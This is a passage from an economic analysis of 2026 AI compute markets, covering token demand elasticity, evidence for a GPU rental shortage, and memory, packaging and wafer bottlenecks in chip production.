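With a 13-fold fall in price, spending rises 1.7× if the elasticity is 1.2 and 7.8× if it is 1.8, but falls by 40% if it is 0.8. Exponential View puts the elasticity at 1.2 to 1.8, which supports the economist's argument reported in Rogelberg (2026), *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*.

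OpenRouter's data show how uncertain such an estimate is. From early January to late November 2026, paid tokens grew 52× while the average price fell 84%, which gives an elasticity of 2.2. This assumes that lower prices caused all the growth, but agents also improved during the year, so use would have grown even at constant prices. If use would have grown 5× anyway, the elasticity is 1.3. If it would have grown 10×, the elasticity is 0.9, and falling prices on their own would have reduced spending.

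Demand has also become less responsive to price. OpenRouter's elasticity measure fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). In the latest four-week comparison, paid tokens rose 39% but spending did not rise. Some of the fall in the average price comes from customers switching to cheaper models. Citadel Securities (2026) saw signs of the same switch in a wider spending index in June.

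Demand for the best models can grow even as their share of tokens shrinks. Closed models' share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from 69% in December 2025 to 22% in late November 2026, but the number of tokens they handled rose about 15-fold because the total grew so much. They still account for nearly three quarters of customers' spending. Closed models are not always large, so this is only rough evidence about the demand for large ones.

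*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US spending on AI compute grew about 2.4× a year in 2024 and 2025, computing capacity about 3×, and quality-adjusted AI output about 21×. Each unit of capacity therefore produced roughly seven times as much quality-adjusted output as the year before, so a forecast that assumes the number of chips will grow as fast as AI use would be far too high.

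### The case that demand is overstated

Some token counts include the same text many times. OpenRouter's agent accounts averaged 112 turns per conversation in October, so an agent's first instructions may be counted more than 100 times. Adding up company totals can also count a request twice, once at a service like OpenRouter and again at the developer whose model answers it. The Decoder argued in October 2025 that Google's token total mostly reflected computing effort rather than real use. Computing effort is the relevant measure for estimating pressure on chips, but it is weak evidence that people want more AI.

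Some companies have encouraged token use for its own sake. Meta had an internal leaderboard called Claudeonomics, with badges such as "Token Legend", according to Prompted's *The Token Economy*. Some employees reportedly left agents running overnight to climb the rankings. The newsletter cites the same monthly figure of 60 trillion tokens that Epoch AI used for its low estimate, so even that estimate includes some waste. OpenRouter suggests that the fading appeal of "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, may help explain why spending has lagged behind token use since October.

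Subscriptions hide the cost of tokens from users, who pay nothing extra for each one until they reach a limit. The blog DSHR (2026) reports a SemiAnalysis estimate of how much developers lose on heavy subscribers. The estimate assumes that API prices are four times the cost of generating tokens, and finds that a user who reaches only 25% of the limit gives the developer a gross margin of −25% at best. On a $200 subscription, that user receives tokens worth $1,000 at API prices, which cost the developer $250 to generate. DSHR considers the assumed markup implausibly high, and a smaller one would mean larger losses.

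With an elasticity of 1.2, if developers raised the price by 25% to cover the cost of serving this user, use would fall by about 23%. If they charged the full API price, which is five times the current price, use would fall by about 85%. These figures are rough because subscribers may respond differently from API customers, but they show how much of today's demand could depend on the subsidy.

Customer spending is harder to inflate than token counts. Spending on OpenRouter grew 8.4× between January and November 2026, even though prices fell. But payment doesn't prove that the tokens are useful. In *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, the economist DeLong asks whether customers are buying tokens because they help now or to prepare for better models, and he thinks nobody knows. He also calls many of the payments between AI companies "very funny money".

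Wasted and subsidised tokens occupy chips just as useful ones do, so they can contribute to a real shortage. But companies can cut them quickly when prices rise or budgets tighten, while new chips and data centres take much longer to build. A forecast that treats all current use as lasting demand could therefore overstate how long a shortage will continue.

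## Testing whether there is a shortage

A company that complains of too few chips may only mean that chips cost more than it would like to pay, so a testable definition of shortage has to exclude that case. Chips are in shortage if buyers willing to pay the going price can't get them, or if rents for existing chips rise even though better chips keep arriving. The first condition is met when sellers hold their prices steady and run out. The second is needed because sellers with flexible prices may instead raise them until demand falls to what they can supply, and such a market would never meet the first condition.

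### Signs of a shortage, most reliable first

1. Rental prices of old chips. An H100 does the same work every year and its owner has already paid for it, so changes in its rent mostly reflect demand and the supply of alternatives.
2. Sold-out capacity and waiting times. Cloud companies seldom change their hourly prices, so a shortage often appears first as missing capacity. A provider can also sell out because it charges too little.
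3. Contract length. Tenants who fear running out accept longer terms and pay more in advance. But lenders also like long contracts, so terms can lengthen for financial reasons.
4. Rationing by AI companies. Usage limits can mean that a company lacks chips, or that its subscriptions are too cheap.
5. Vacancy in data centres. This measures empty space in buildings, which may have little to do with the number of chips.

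For the first sign, a rising rent needs a baseline. As new chips do more work per dollar, the rent of an old chip should fall at about the same rate:

expected rent = earlier rent × g^(−t)

Here g is the yearly growth in price-performance and t is the time in years. With Epoch AI's estimate of 1.49× a year, rents should fall by a third each year, or about 3% a month. Dividing the actual rent by the expected rent shows whether the market has tightened (above 1) or loosened (below 1).

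### The shortage of 2023

The rush for H100s in 2023 drove up rental prices as well as sales. Eugene Cheah, who runs the AI cloud company Featherless AI, wrote in October 2024 that H100s first rented for about $4.70 an hour and peaked at more than $8 in 2023. By then, several marketplaces offered them for under $2, about 75% below the peak.

Better chips explain almost none of that fall, since price-performance improved only about 6% a year up to mid-2024. Supply had caught up, and tenants who had reserved more chips than they needed were renting out the surplus. Waiting times were an earlier sign of this than the lowest prices. In February 2024 the bank UBS estimated that the wait for a new H100 had dropped from 8–11 months to 3–4 months.

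Rents then fell gradually for another year. Most people in the market expected them to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and financial analysts criticised cloud companies for assuming chips would stay useful for six years.

### Rents in 2026

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to an index by SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis bases the index on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers and checks it against actual deals, but it isn't disinterested, because it also arranges some deals itself. If the price had fallen in line with improvements in chips, it would have been $1.44 in March, so the actual price was 1.6 times the expected one. If chips improved more slowly, by 25% a year, the ratio would still be 1.5.

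When SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, so new customers had to wait about five months. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier, when the previous shortage was keeping prices high.

Large cloud companies raised prices too. Amazon cut its H100 prices by more than 40% in June 2025, but in January 2026 it raised the price of reserving H200 servers for short periods by about 15%. By spring, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for a B200 on Amazon's spot market, where prices change with demand.

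The table applies the test to these rents and to later figures. The B200 changes come from the data firm Silicon Data, as reported in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The November figure comes from SemiAnalysis.

| Rent | Period | Actual change | Expected change | Actual ÷ expected rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 to March 2026 | +38% | −15% | 1.6 |
| B200, spot | May to November 2026 | +28% | −18% | 1.6 |
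| B200, 12-month contract | May to November 2026 | +22% | −18% | 1.5 |
| B200, 24-month contract | May to November 2026 | +14% | −18% | 1.4 |
| B300 and GB300, contracts | November 2026 | −10% | −3% | 0.93 |

Comparing contracts of different lengths helps distinguish a lasting shortage from a brief spike. If only spot prices had risen, tenants would be paying extra for a few busy weeks. But between May and November, the price of 12-month contracts rose 22% and that of 24-month contracts rose 14%. If both cost the same per hour in May, the price for the second year rose only 6%. November prices therefore implied a shortage that would last for months and ease within about a year.

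The last row of the table shows the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). An index of actual deals from the data firm Ornn also shows the B300 down 24% since mid-October, and the H200 down 16% and the B200 about 9% since early November, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). These falls followed a steep climb. The B200 was still 48% above its late August level, so it had risen about 62% before it began to fall.

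SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centres, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell GPUs from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, roughly what its large customers already paid.

SemiAnalysis attributes the November fall in prices to new supply. Nvidia is helping smaller cloud companies open more than 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for contracts of one to three years. The US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies has left about 300 more megawatts without tenants, and SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts, some of it for short-term rental. If the first two amounts were all GB300s, they would be about 430,000 GPUs, or 1.1 million H100e. That is less than 3% of all the AI compute sold by September 2026. Such a small addition can move prices because developers have already taken most of the rest on long contracts.

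SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that there are now two markets, with rents still rising sharply for large clusters with fast links between chips and falling mainly for clusters of under 5,000 GPUs with slower networks. SpaceX rents out computing capacity, which gives Musk an interest in high rents. But it was also looking for chips to run its Grok models, and would consider only GB300s that were already switched on. Other buyers could by then negotiate for 20,000 GB300s starting in February 2027, a wait of two to three months, which is about half as long as in spring.

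Price levels are harder to compare than price changes. In mid-October, one index of H100 deals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An analyst who switched from the first measure to the second would find a false 29% rise. In late November, Ornn's index put the H200 at $6.53. The H200's larger memory is valuable for agents, but a price 2.4 times the H100's probably also reflects a different mix of contracts. The difference between $2.35 in March and $2.74 in October is weak evidence of a rise because the two figures come from different indices.

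### Contract length and the price of short notice

In spring, cloud companies could choose their customers and ask for longer contracts. Small developers that used to sign for one to three years sought contracts of more than four years, and some agreed to pay over 20% in advance.

By autumn, short contracts cost far more than long ones. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared company disclosures and found that CoreWeave earned about $40 million per megawatt per year on contracts of three to six months. Five-year contracts brought in $9.7–18.7 million. A megawatt runs about 480 GB300s, or 4.2 million GPU-hours a year, so these figures convert to:

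- about $9.50 per GPU-hour for three to six months
- $2.30 to $4.45 per GPU-hour for five years

The first figure is close to SpaceX's reduced price, which suggests that both are realistic. Part of the gap exists because companies signed at different times. The lowest five-year figure comes from a deal between Microsoft and the data centre company IREN in November 2025, before most of the rise in rents. Still, no tenant would pay two to four times as much for a few months if it could easily get a long contract that started at once.

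### Usage limits and products withdrawn

In late March, some of the heaviest users of Claude reached their five-hour usage limit in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their limits faster at peak hours, and stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from using flat-rate subscriptions. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April that paying customers had also suffered outages.

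Anthropic's stricter limits at peak hours suggest that it was running out of chips at those times. Companies also have a financial reason to limit use, because heavy users of a flat-rate subscription can cost more than they pay. But a token costs about the same to generate at any hour, so if Anthropic had only wanted to stop those losses, it could have used the same limits all day. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, told Scientific American that AI companies ration because they would rather keep serving everyone than raise prices, which fits the first condition for a shortage.

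Anthropic's shortage was partly a result of its own caution. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, and has signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than take that risk. When Anthropic tightened its usage limits, OpenAI said it would double its own. OpenAI had about 50% more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, so a user turned away by one company could often go to the other.

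OpenAI began to close Sora, its video generation service, as the number of developers using its programming assistant Codex each week reached four million. Generating video takes a lot of compute, so closing Sora freed chips for a product in greater demand. This is weaker evidence of a shortage than the peak-hour limits, because companies also close products that earn too little.

Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 is better evidence of a shortage. By taking over a competitor's site, Anthropic added about a quarter to the computing capacity it had at the end of 2025. The bank HSBC estimates that SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google cost $22–50 million per megawatt per year, more than any of the five-year contracts that Cape Fear Advisors examined. After an initial period, either side can end these deals with 90 days' notice.

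In November, Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. It may only be switching to better chips, so the decision isn't clear evidence of a surplus. A Blackwell GPU rents for $10–12 an hour, or $4.00–4.80 per H100e, which is less than the $5 SpaceX was asking new tenants for the H200s.

### Vacancy and the missing 12 gigawatts

The property firm CBRE put vacancy in the main North American data centre markets at 2.8% in mid-2024 and 1.6% in mid-2025. Vacancy has kept falling worldwide, and AI companies take new space as soon as it opens, according to Cawley's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026). These figures show that space is scarce, but they are not a reliable measure of whether chips are. H100s became cheaper over the same year that CBRE's vacancy rate fell by almost half. Leased space also counts as occupied, even if the tenant leaves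 it empty for months.

The investment bank Jefferies makes a much larger claim, reported in ANI's *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply by 12 GW* (2026). The bank estimates that demand for data centres was 21.1 GW in 2025 while only 8.9 GW opened, which leaves a shortfall of about 12 GW. It puts the total shortfall for 2021 to 2025 at 20.4 GW. Jefferies calls the analysis proprietary, and the article doesn't explain how the bank measured demand.

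Jefferies may have counted the power needed by chips that companies had bought, since it says that chip forecasts imply more gigawatts than builders can deliver, but those chips can't account for the whole cumulative figure of 20.4 GW. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, and the IEA estimates that AI-focused sites used an average of 17.7 GW that year. At most about 12 GW of purchased chips could therefore have been idle. The rest of the figure must come from other kinds of computing or from capacity that customers said they wanted.

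Demand is easy to overstate when it is measured by what customers say they want. A company that asks five landlords for the same 100 megawatts may be counted as wanting 500 megawatts. Jefferies' 12 GW figure also doesn't specify a price, although customers would want much less space at double the rent. A better measure would be the capacity that customers had signed and paid deposits for but had not received by the agreed date. Until Jefferies publishes its method, the figure supports the view that builders are behind but is weak evidence of how far behind they are.

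### Other explanations for high rents

Of the possible explanations, over-ordering has the best precedent. If buyers reserve more chips than they need because they fear missing out, unused chips should return to the market once supply improves, and rents should fall quickly, as happened in 2024. Something similar may have started in late 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply", and brokers quoted in its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* think that some start-ups committed to too much capacity. Forss (2026) warns in *The AI infrastructure paradox* that announced demand is a poor guide to lasting investment.

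But over-ordering alone doesn't explain the shortage in the spring, when Anthropic was turning away demand from paying customers and token use was growing several-fold a year. Over-ordering probably made the shortage worse without causing it. How much worse is unknown, because brokers hear about the chips tenants want to get rid of but not the ones they keep.

A related explanation is that tenants hold chips idle. SemiAnalysis found that customers renting chips by the hour refused to give them up even after prices rose, because they doubted they could get them back. If much of the world's capacity were idle, developers would have plenty of spare chips at busy times. But Axios reports that Anthropic schedules its training around peak hours. Smaller tenants may well waste more, but few publish how much of their rented time they use.

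More expensive memory did reduce supply. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory, and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled orders as a result. But if higher costs alone explained the rise in rents, rents would rise mainly for new machines and owners' margins would stay about the same. The H100's rent rose by $0.65 an hour even though its owners didn't have to buy any new memory. For new machines, Bernstein's figures imply that more expensive memory adds about $1.2 million to the cost of a Rubin rack, or $0.38 per GPU-hour over five years of continuous use of its 72 GPUs. By Cape Fear Advisors' figures, building a site and filling it with chips costs only $2.00 to $2.70 per GPU-hour over five years, while short contracts bring in $9.50.

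The evidence best fits the explanation that a few companies are taking most of the new supply while their own use grows. This explanation predicts long contracts, high prices for the remaining capacity, and a sharp response when a large tenant releases some chips, and all three have happened. For most of 2026, large developers and hyperscalers leased nearly all new capacity for as long as five years, because they could borrow more easily than smaller firms. They also renewed their leases on old H100s, so those chips never returned to the open market. When Anthropic gave up its H200s, SpaceX offered them at 23% below the market price.

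### Who is short of chips

Frontier developers do not have enough chips they can use immediately. They have first claim on new capacity and pay the lowest rates on long contracts, but the chips arrive months or years later. To cover the gap, Anthropic made the $5 billion of expensive short-term commitments shown in its third-quarter accounts.

Ordinary cloud customers had the most trouble renting chips in spring, when they often couldn't get them for any length of time. By December they could rent small clusters again, at prices that were falling but still high.

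Start-ups that couldn't commit to five-year contracts had little access to new chips for most of 2026, and SpaceX charged them up to 50% more than it charged its largest customers. Other start-ups had signed for more capacity than they needed and rented out the excess. The new contracts of one to three years should help most those start-ups that can't make long commitments.

Universities are limited more by money than by the availability of chips. In 2024, while H100 rental prices were falling, Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, and two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at 3 out of 5 or lower. A shortage reduces how much computing a fixed budget can buy. A $100,000 grant would have rented eight H100s for 306 days at October 2025 prices, but for 222 days at March 2026 prices.

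## Finding the limiting part in chip production

An AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, and the scarcest of these sets how many chips the industry can finish:

chips = the smallest, over all parts, of (supply of the part × yield ÷ amount per chip)

The scarcest part limits chip production, after accounting for yield, the share of parts that survive manufacturing. Extra supply of any other part adds to inventory without increasing output. Packaging was the scarcest part in late 2024 and early 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the scarcest during 2025.

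### From wafer to server

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It projects circuit patterns onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cuts the finished wafer into pieces called dies. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can print with it. Names such as "5 nm" and "3 nm" refer to generations of this process, and smaller numbers mean newer generations.

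SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM by stacking 8 or 12 dies of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, with wires running vertically through them. TSMC then mounts the processor and several stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This step, called CoWoS packaging, is needed because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between the processor and the memory. Finally, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn build the packaged chips into servers.

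Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase, which implies that spending on it rose from about $12 billion to $32 billion. The table shows how the shares changed.

| Component | Share of cost, first quarter of 2024 | Share of cost, fourth quarter of 2025 |
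|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Processor dies | 14% | 13% |
| Boards and other parts | 15% | 10% |

Epoch AI puts HBM's share of costs at 48–56% in the earlier quarter and 60–67% in the later one if only the cost of HBM is uncertain. If the estimates of all other costs are also off, in the opposite direction, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73%. These ranges overlap, but the share probably did rise because newer chips carry much more memory. Nvidia's B300, the GPU in a GB300 rack, has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in the H200.

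A part's share of a chip's cost doesn't show whether that part limits production. Processor dies make up only 13% of the cost, but nobody can sell a chip without one. Because a chip sells for far more than its parts cost, designers will pay a lot more for a scarce part rather than lose a sale. Even at the memory prices forecast for 2027, the HBM for a Rubin GPU would cost only a little over a quarter of the GPU's estimated price.

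### How to recognise the limiting part

Start with the share of world output that AI chips use:

share = chips made × amount per chip ÷ yield ÷ world output of the part

If AI chips use a tenth of the world's supply of a part, their designers can get 50% more of it by outbidding other buyers for another 5% of the supply. If AI chips already use nearly all of the supply, their designers have to wait for new capacity. AI's share should be calculated from what factories could make rather than what they sold. AI companies buy nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), for example, so their share of sales would be near 100% even in a glut.

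Prices help distinguish these cases. A part is probably scarce if its price rises steeply while the quantity sold hardly changes. However, a supplier that prefers stable prices may ration its customers instead, in which case the price gives little indication of scarcity.

How long a shortage lasts depends on how long it takes to add capacity. If a supplier can install new machines in an existing building, the shortage may end within a year, but if it has to build a new factory, the shortage lasts several years.

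### Packaging in 2024, memory in 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. TSMC expanded that output through 2025, and the designers' share fell to 80–85%. TSMC could expand packaging quickly because it needs less demanding equipment than printing processors does.

The designers' share of HBM jumped in the first quarter of 2025, and by the second half of the year they were using nearly all of it. US export rules had freed up HBM by closing off the Chinese market, but the designers' demand grew faster than this freed supply because they were making more chips and putting more memory in each. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI estimates that the designers used around 90% of both CoWoS and HBM by value.

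AI chips used only 11% to 12% of leading-edge processor wafers in these two years. The factories making these wafers were also busy, but mostly with chips for phones, computers and networking equipment. AI chip designers could therefore get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, so processor wafers limit AI chip production less strictly than memory does.

Data from the last quarter of 2024 alone make HBM look more plentiful than it was. About 38% of the supply fell outside the four designers' estimated use, which Epoch AI links to Chinese companies stockpiling before the export rules took effect. This remainder can also include unused capacity and errors in the estimates, so the yearly totals are more reliable. Even for 2025, Epoch AI's model gives a 5% chance that the designers' estimated use of HBM exceeds the estimated world supply, which is impossible and would mean that at least one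 of the estimates is wrong.

By 2026 packaging was no longer the main problem. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that TSMC would expand to between 120,000 and 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of the year. The gap between supply and demand would shrink from about 20% to 10%.

Nvidia's certification explains which memory makers get orders better than it explains the HBM shortage. A memory maker can't sell HBM for an Nvidia chip until Nvidia has certified it, and TechSoda argues that this approval is now the real limit. But if it were, suppliers with a small share of Nvidia's orders would have HBM left over. Samsung, which had an estimated 20% to 30% of the orders for Rubin, has sold all the HBM it can make in 2027 and customers keep asking for more, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*.

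### How many chips a supply of HBM allows

In December 2024 Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers. Suppose memory makers supply the same number of current stacks, each with 12 layers of 3 gigabytes, or 36 gigabytes in total. A B300 needs 288 ÷ 36, or 8 of them:

7 million ÷ 8 = 875,000 B300s

If packaging ruins 5% of the chips, 831,000 are left. For comparison, the 1.5 million GPUs that Nvidia had sold for GB300 racks by the end of 2025 needed 12 million memory stacks.

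The type of stack matters. Samsung's shipment was worth about $1.4 billion, or $200 a stack, which suggests the stacks were an older, smaller kind. If they held 16 gigabytes each, they contained only as much memory as 389,000 B300s, and the B300 couldn't have used them anyway.

The same amount of memory can also support very different amounts of computing. The 875,000 B300s are worth 2.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Rubin also has 288 gigabytes, in eight stacks of the newer HBM4, so 7 million of those stacks would again be enough for 875,000 GPUs. But each Rubin GPU is worth 8.8 H100e, for a total of 7.7 million. HBM therefore limits the number of chips much more tightly than their combined speed, and compute sold can grow several times faster than memory supply in a year when buyers switch to a faster chip.

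Designers can also put less memory in each chip. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that, according to SK Hynix, some customers want stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 so that they can build more chips from a limited supply. The 84 million layers in the example would make 10.5 million 8-layer stacks, enough for 1.3 million GPUs. Each GPU would have 192 gigabytes, or 256 if newer dies held 4 gigabytes per layer instead of 3. The shorter stacks leave each GPU less room for the cached text that AI agents depend on. Using the same number of layers also requires 50% more processors and packaging, so a shortage could move from HBM to one of those.

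### Why phones and computers pay more

A Micron executive said in May that HBM takes more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio rises with each generation (Otto, 2026, *Micron*). Vertical wires and a much wider connection to the processor take up part of each HBM die, which leaves less area for storing data. Stacking also wastes good dies, since one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of working after assembly, 89% of 12-layer stacks work (0.99^12), compared with 92% of 8-layer ones. Samsung expects the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, to have larger dies and need more wiring steps.

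HBM takes more wafers per bit than ordinary DRAM, so shifting wafers to HBM spreads the shortage to other products. Suppose a memory maker uses 20 of every 100 wafers for HBM and 80 for ordinary DRAM. If it doubles HBM production without adding wafers, ordinary DRAM drops to 60 wafers and its output falls by a quarter. If HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit, the total number of bits falls by about 15%.

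Micron's average DRAM price nearly doubled in half a year. In the three months to May 2026, its DRAM revenue rose 67% from the previous quarter. Prices rose by a little over 60% and the number of bits sold by only a few per cent, according to the transcript in Moo Live's *Micron Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call*. In the next quarter, prices rose by almost another fifth, while the number of bits sold again grew by only a few per cent, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Some of the increase came from selling more expensive types of memory, but a price rise of that size with almost flat volume is a clear sign of scarcity.

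Makers of consumer products are also paying these prices. Micron's margin on consumer memory reached 88%, and the division that sells it was the only one to ship less memory than in the previous quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. Micron expects the number of phones and computers sold to fall in 2026. Samsung's chip division earned 106.5 trillion won of the company's 107.4 trillion won profit (about $80 billion) in the third quarter. The rest of the company, which includes one of the world's largest phone businesses, earned less than 1% of the profit, probably in part because memory is expensive.

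AI servers also compete directly with phones for memory, since Nvidia's Vera processor uses the same low-power DRAM. TrendForce's *Why AI Inference Is Quietly Rewriting the Memory Market?* (2026) reports that Nvidia halved the amount of this memory on its Vera Rubin modules because suppliers hadn't allocated enough for 2027. GF Securities had said Nvidia cut memory to save money. Both explanations can be true, but if TrendForce is right, Nvidia couldn't have got the full amount in time even by paying more.

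### Results and new factories

Memory makers' revenue has grown much faster than TSMC's over the past year. SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 104.6 trillion won, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and its operating margin was 80%, according to Nam (2026) in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Micron's revenue in the quarter to August was $54.2 billion, almost five times as much as a year earlier, and its gross margin was 87%. TSMC's third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion. It grew 51% in Taiwan dollars, but gross margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4%, mainly because of the cost of starting 2 nm production, as 张 reports in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*.

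Judged by price, memory is much scarcer than processor wafers. The real difference may be smaller, though, because TSMC plans capacity with its customers years ahead and may choose to charge less than buyers would pay in a shortage.

All four companies are expanding. TSMC is working on about 20 factories at once instead of its usual four or five, and plans capital spending of $60–64 billion in 2026. Samsung is putting 76.8 trillion won into its chip division this year. SK Hynix says its spending will rise considerably in 2027, partly for its first factory in Yongin. The table lists the main dates the companies have announced, including the TSMC dates reported in Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026).

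| Factory | Product | Date | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, South Korea | DRAM for HBM | end of 2026 | full capacity |
| TSMC Tainan, Taiwan | 3 nm processors | first half of 2027 | mass production |
| Micron Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM | mid-2027 | sizeable shipments |
| Micron Idaho 1, US | DRAM | mid-2027 | first wafers |
| TSMC Arizona 2, US | 3 nm processors | third quarter of 2027 | production |
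| TSMC Tainan, additional factory | 3 nm processors | first half of 2028 | production |
| TSMC Kumamoto 2, Japan | 3 nm processors | 2028 | mass production |
| Micron Japan expansion | DRAM | second half of 2028 | first output |
| Micron Idaho 2, US | DRAM | late 2028 | first wafers |
| Micron New York, US | DRAM | 2030 | first wafers |

A factory that produces its first wafers in mid-2027 still has to install more machines and raise its yield, and HBM then needs stacking and testing. The factory's effect on the supply of AI chips may therefore not be visible until 2028.

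Lead times depend on how much is already built. Micron's Taiwanese site has an early start date because the company bought a finished building. TSMC announced its additional Tainan factory in October 2026, less than two years before production is planned to start. Micron began designing its second Idaho factory in 2025, about three years before its first wafers are due. It broke ground in New York in January 2026, at least four years before production is due there.

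Micron now expects the first wafers from its first Idaho factory in mid-2027, slightly earlier than the second half of 2027 it forecast in September 2025. Although construction was on time, Micron extended its forecast for the shortage because demand grew faster than it had expected. In December 2025, it expected tight supply to last beyond 2026. By June it said beyond 2027, and in autumn its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said the company couldn't see when supply and demand would balance.

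### Memory, processors or lithography

Memory makers expect memory to remain the limiting part. SK Hynix says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, that customers want more than twice what it can supply, and that the shortage will last through 2030. Samsung expects tight supply in 2028 as well. Epoch AI, which doesn't sell memory, expects the HBM bottleneck to last through 2027. Micron forecasts that the industry's DRAM output will grow by a little over 20% in each of 2027 and 2028, while the amount of compute sold has been growing 2.5× a year.

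SK Hynix's demand figure is the weakest part of this evidence, because a customer may ask all three suppliers for the same memory. Signed contracts are stronger evidence of demand. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 large customers for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. Micron has 26 contracts that require customers to pay for agreed volumes, backed by $32 billion of commitments, mostly cash deposits.

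*SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business* (Hsiao, 2026) suggests that long-term supply contracts are replacing the memory industry's cycle of boom and bust for now. However, the contracts guarantee less than they seem to. In June, Micron's were worth at least $100 billion in total. Those with carmakers generally last three years, and the others typically run to the end of 2030. Spread evenly to that date, the total is about $22 billion a year, or a tenth of Micron's current rate of sales. The $100 billion is a conservative figure because it assumes the lowest agreed price and volume, but those are the terms that would matter in a slump. Memory makers have repeatedly built too much capacity after a price spike, and prices have then collapsed (Fortune, 2026).

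SK Hynix is trying to avoid this by constructing buildings early but equipping them only as demand appears, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. If demand holds up, finished buildings would let it add memory production in less than the usual three or four years. Its announced floor space therefore overstates how much memory it will produce.

The next limit may be 3 nm wafers, because AI chips are moving to that process. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a version of 5 nm, but Rubin uses 3 nm, where it competes with phone and computer processors for capacity. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but for 3 nm it is building new factories and converting 5 nm machines in Taiwan, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a report on the company's October earnings call. If AI's use of leading-edge wafers doubles each year and capacity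 grows by 25% a year, AI's share rises from 12% in 2025 to 31% in 2027 and 49% in 2028. Its share of 3 nm alone could be much higher. As AI's share grows, outbidding phone makers gets harder because they have fewer wafers left to give up.

But TSMC has several ways to respond before then. Two new 3 nm factories start production in 2027, and TSMC plans to more than double its 2 nm capacity that year, which gives phone makers an alternative to 3 nm. Expensive memory is also holding back phone sales. TSMC says higher component prices are hurting price-sensitive consumer products, and every phone its customers don't build frees the capacity needed to make one processor die.

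Lithography could limit both processors and memory, since both are made with EUV machines that TSMC and the memory makers can buy only from ASML. Micron has signed a multi-year supply agreement with ASML, customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's EUV machines, and TSMC describes the supply of equipment as tight. This shows that buyers are worried about getting machines, but not that factories are idle for lack of them. In June, Micron listed construction times, permits and the supply of skilled workers and energy as the factors slowing its expansion. It also asked for more cleanroom space, the dust-free halls where the machines stand.

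Memory will probably be the main limit through 2027, with 3 nm wafers close behind as Rubin production grows. Shorter HBM stacks would make wafers the main limit sooner by letting designers build more chips from the same memory. Lithography is more likely to limit production from 2028, when many of the new cleanrooms open and TSMC and the memory makers need machines for them at the same time. An early sign of this would be a finished cleanroom with a delayed start date, because its owner would have the space but not the equipment.

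## Judging how fast data centres and their power supply can grow

Chips need a building, cooling and electricity before they can run. If these come late, extra memory and processors stay in storage.

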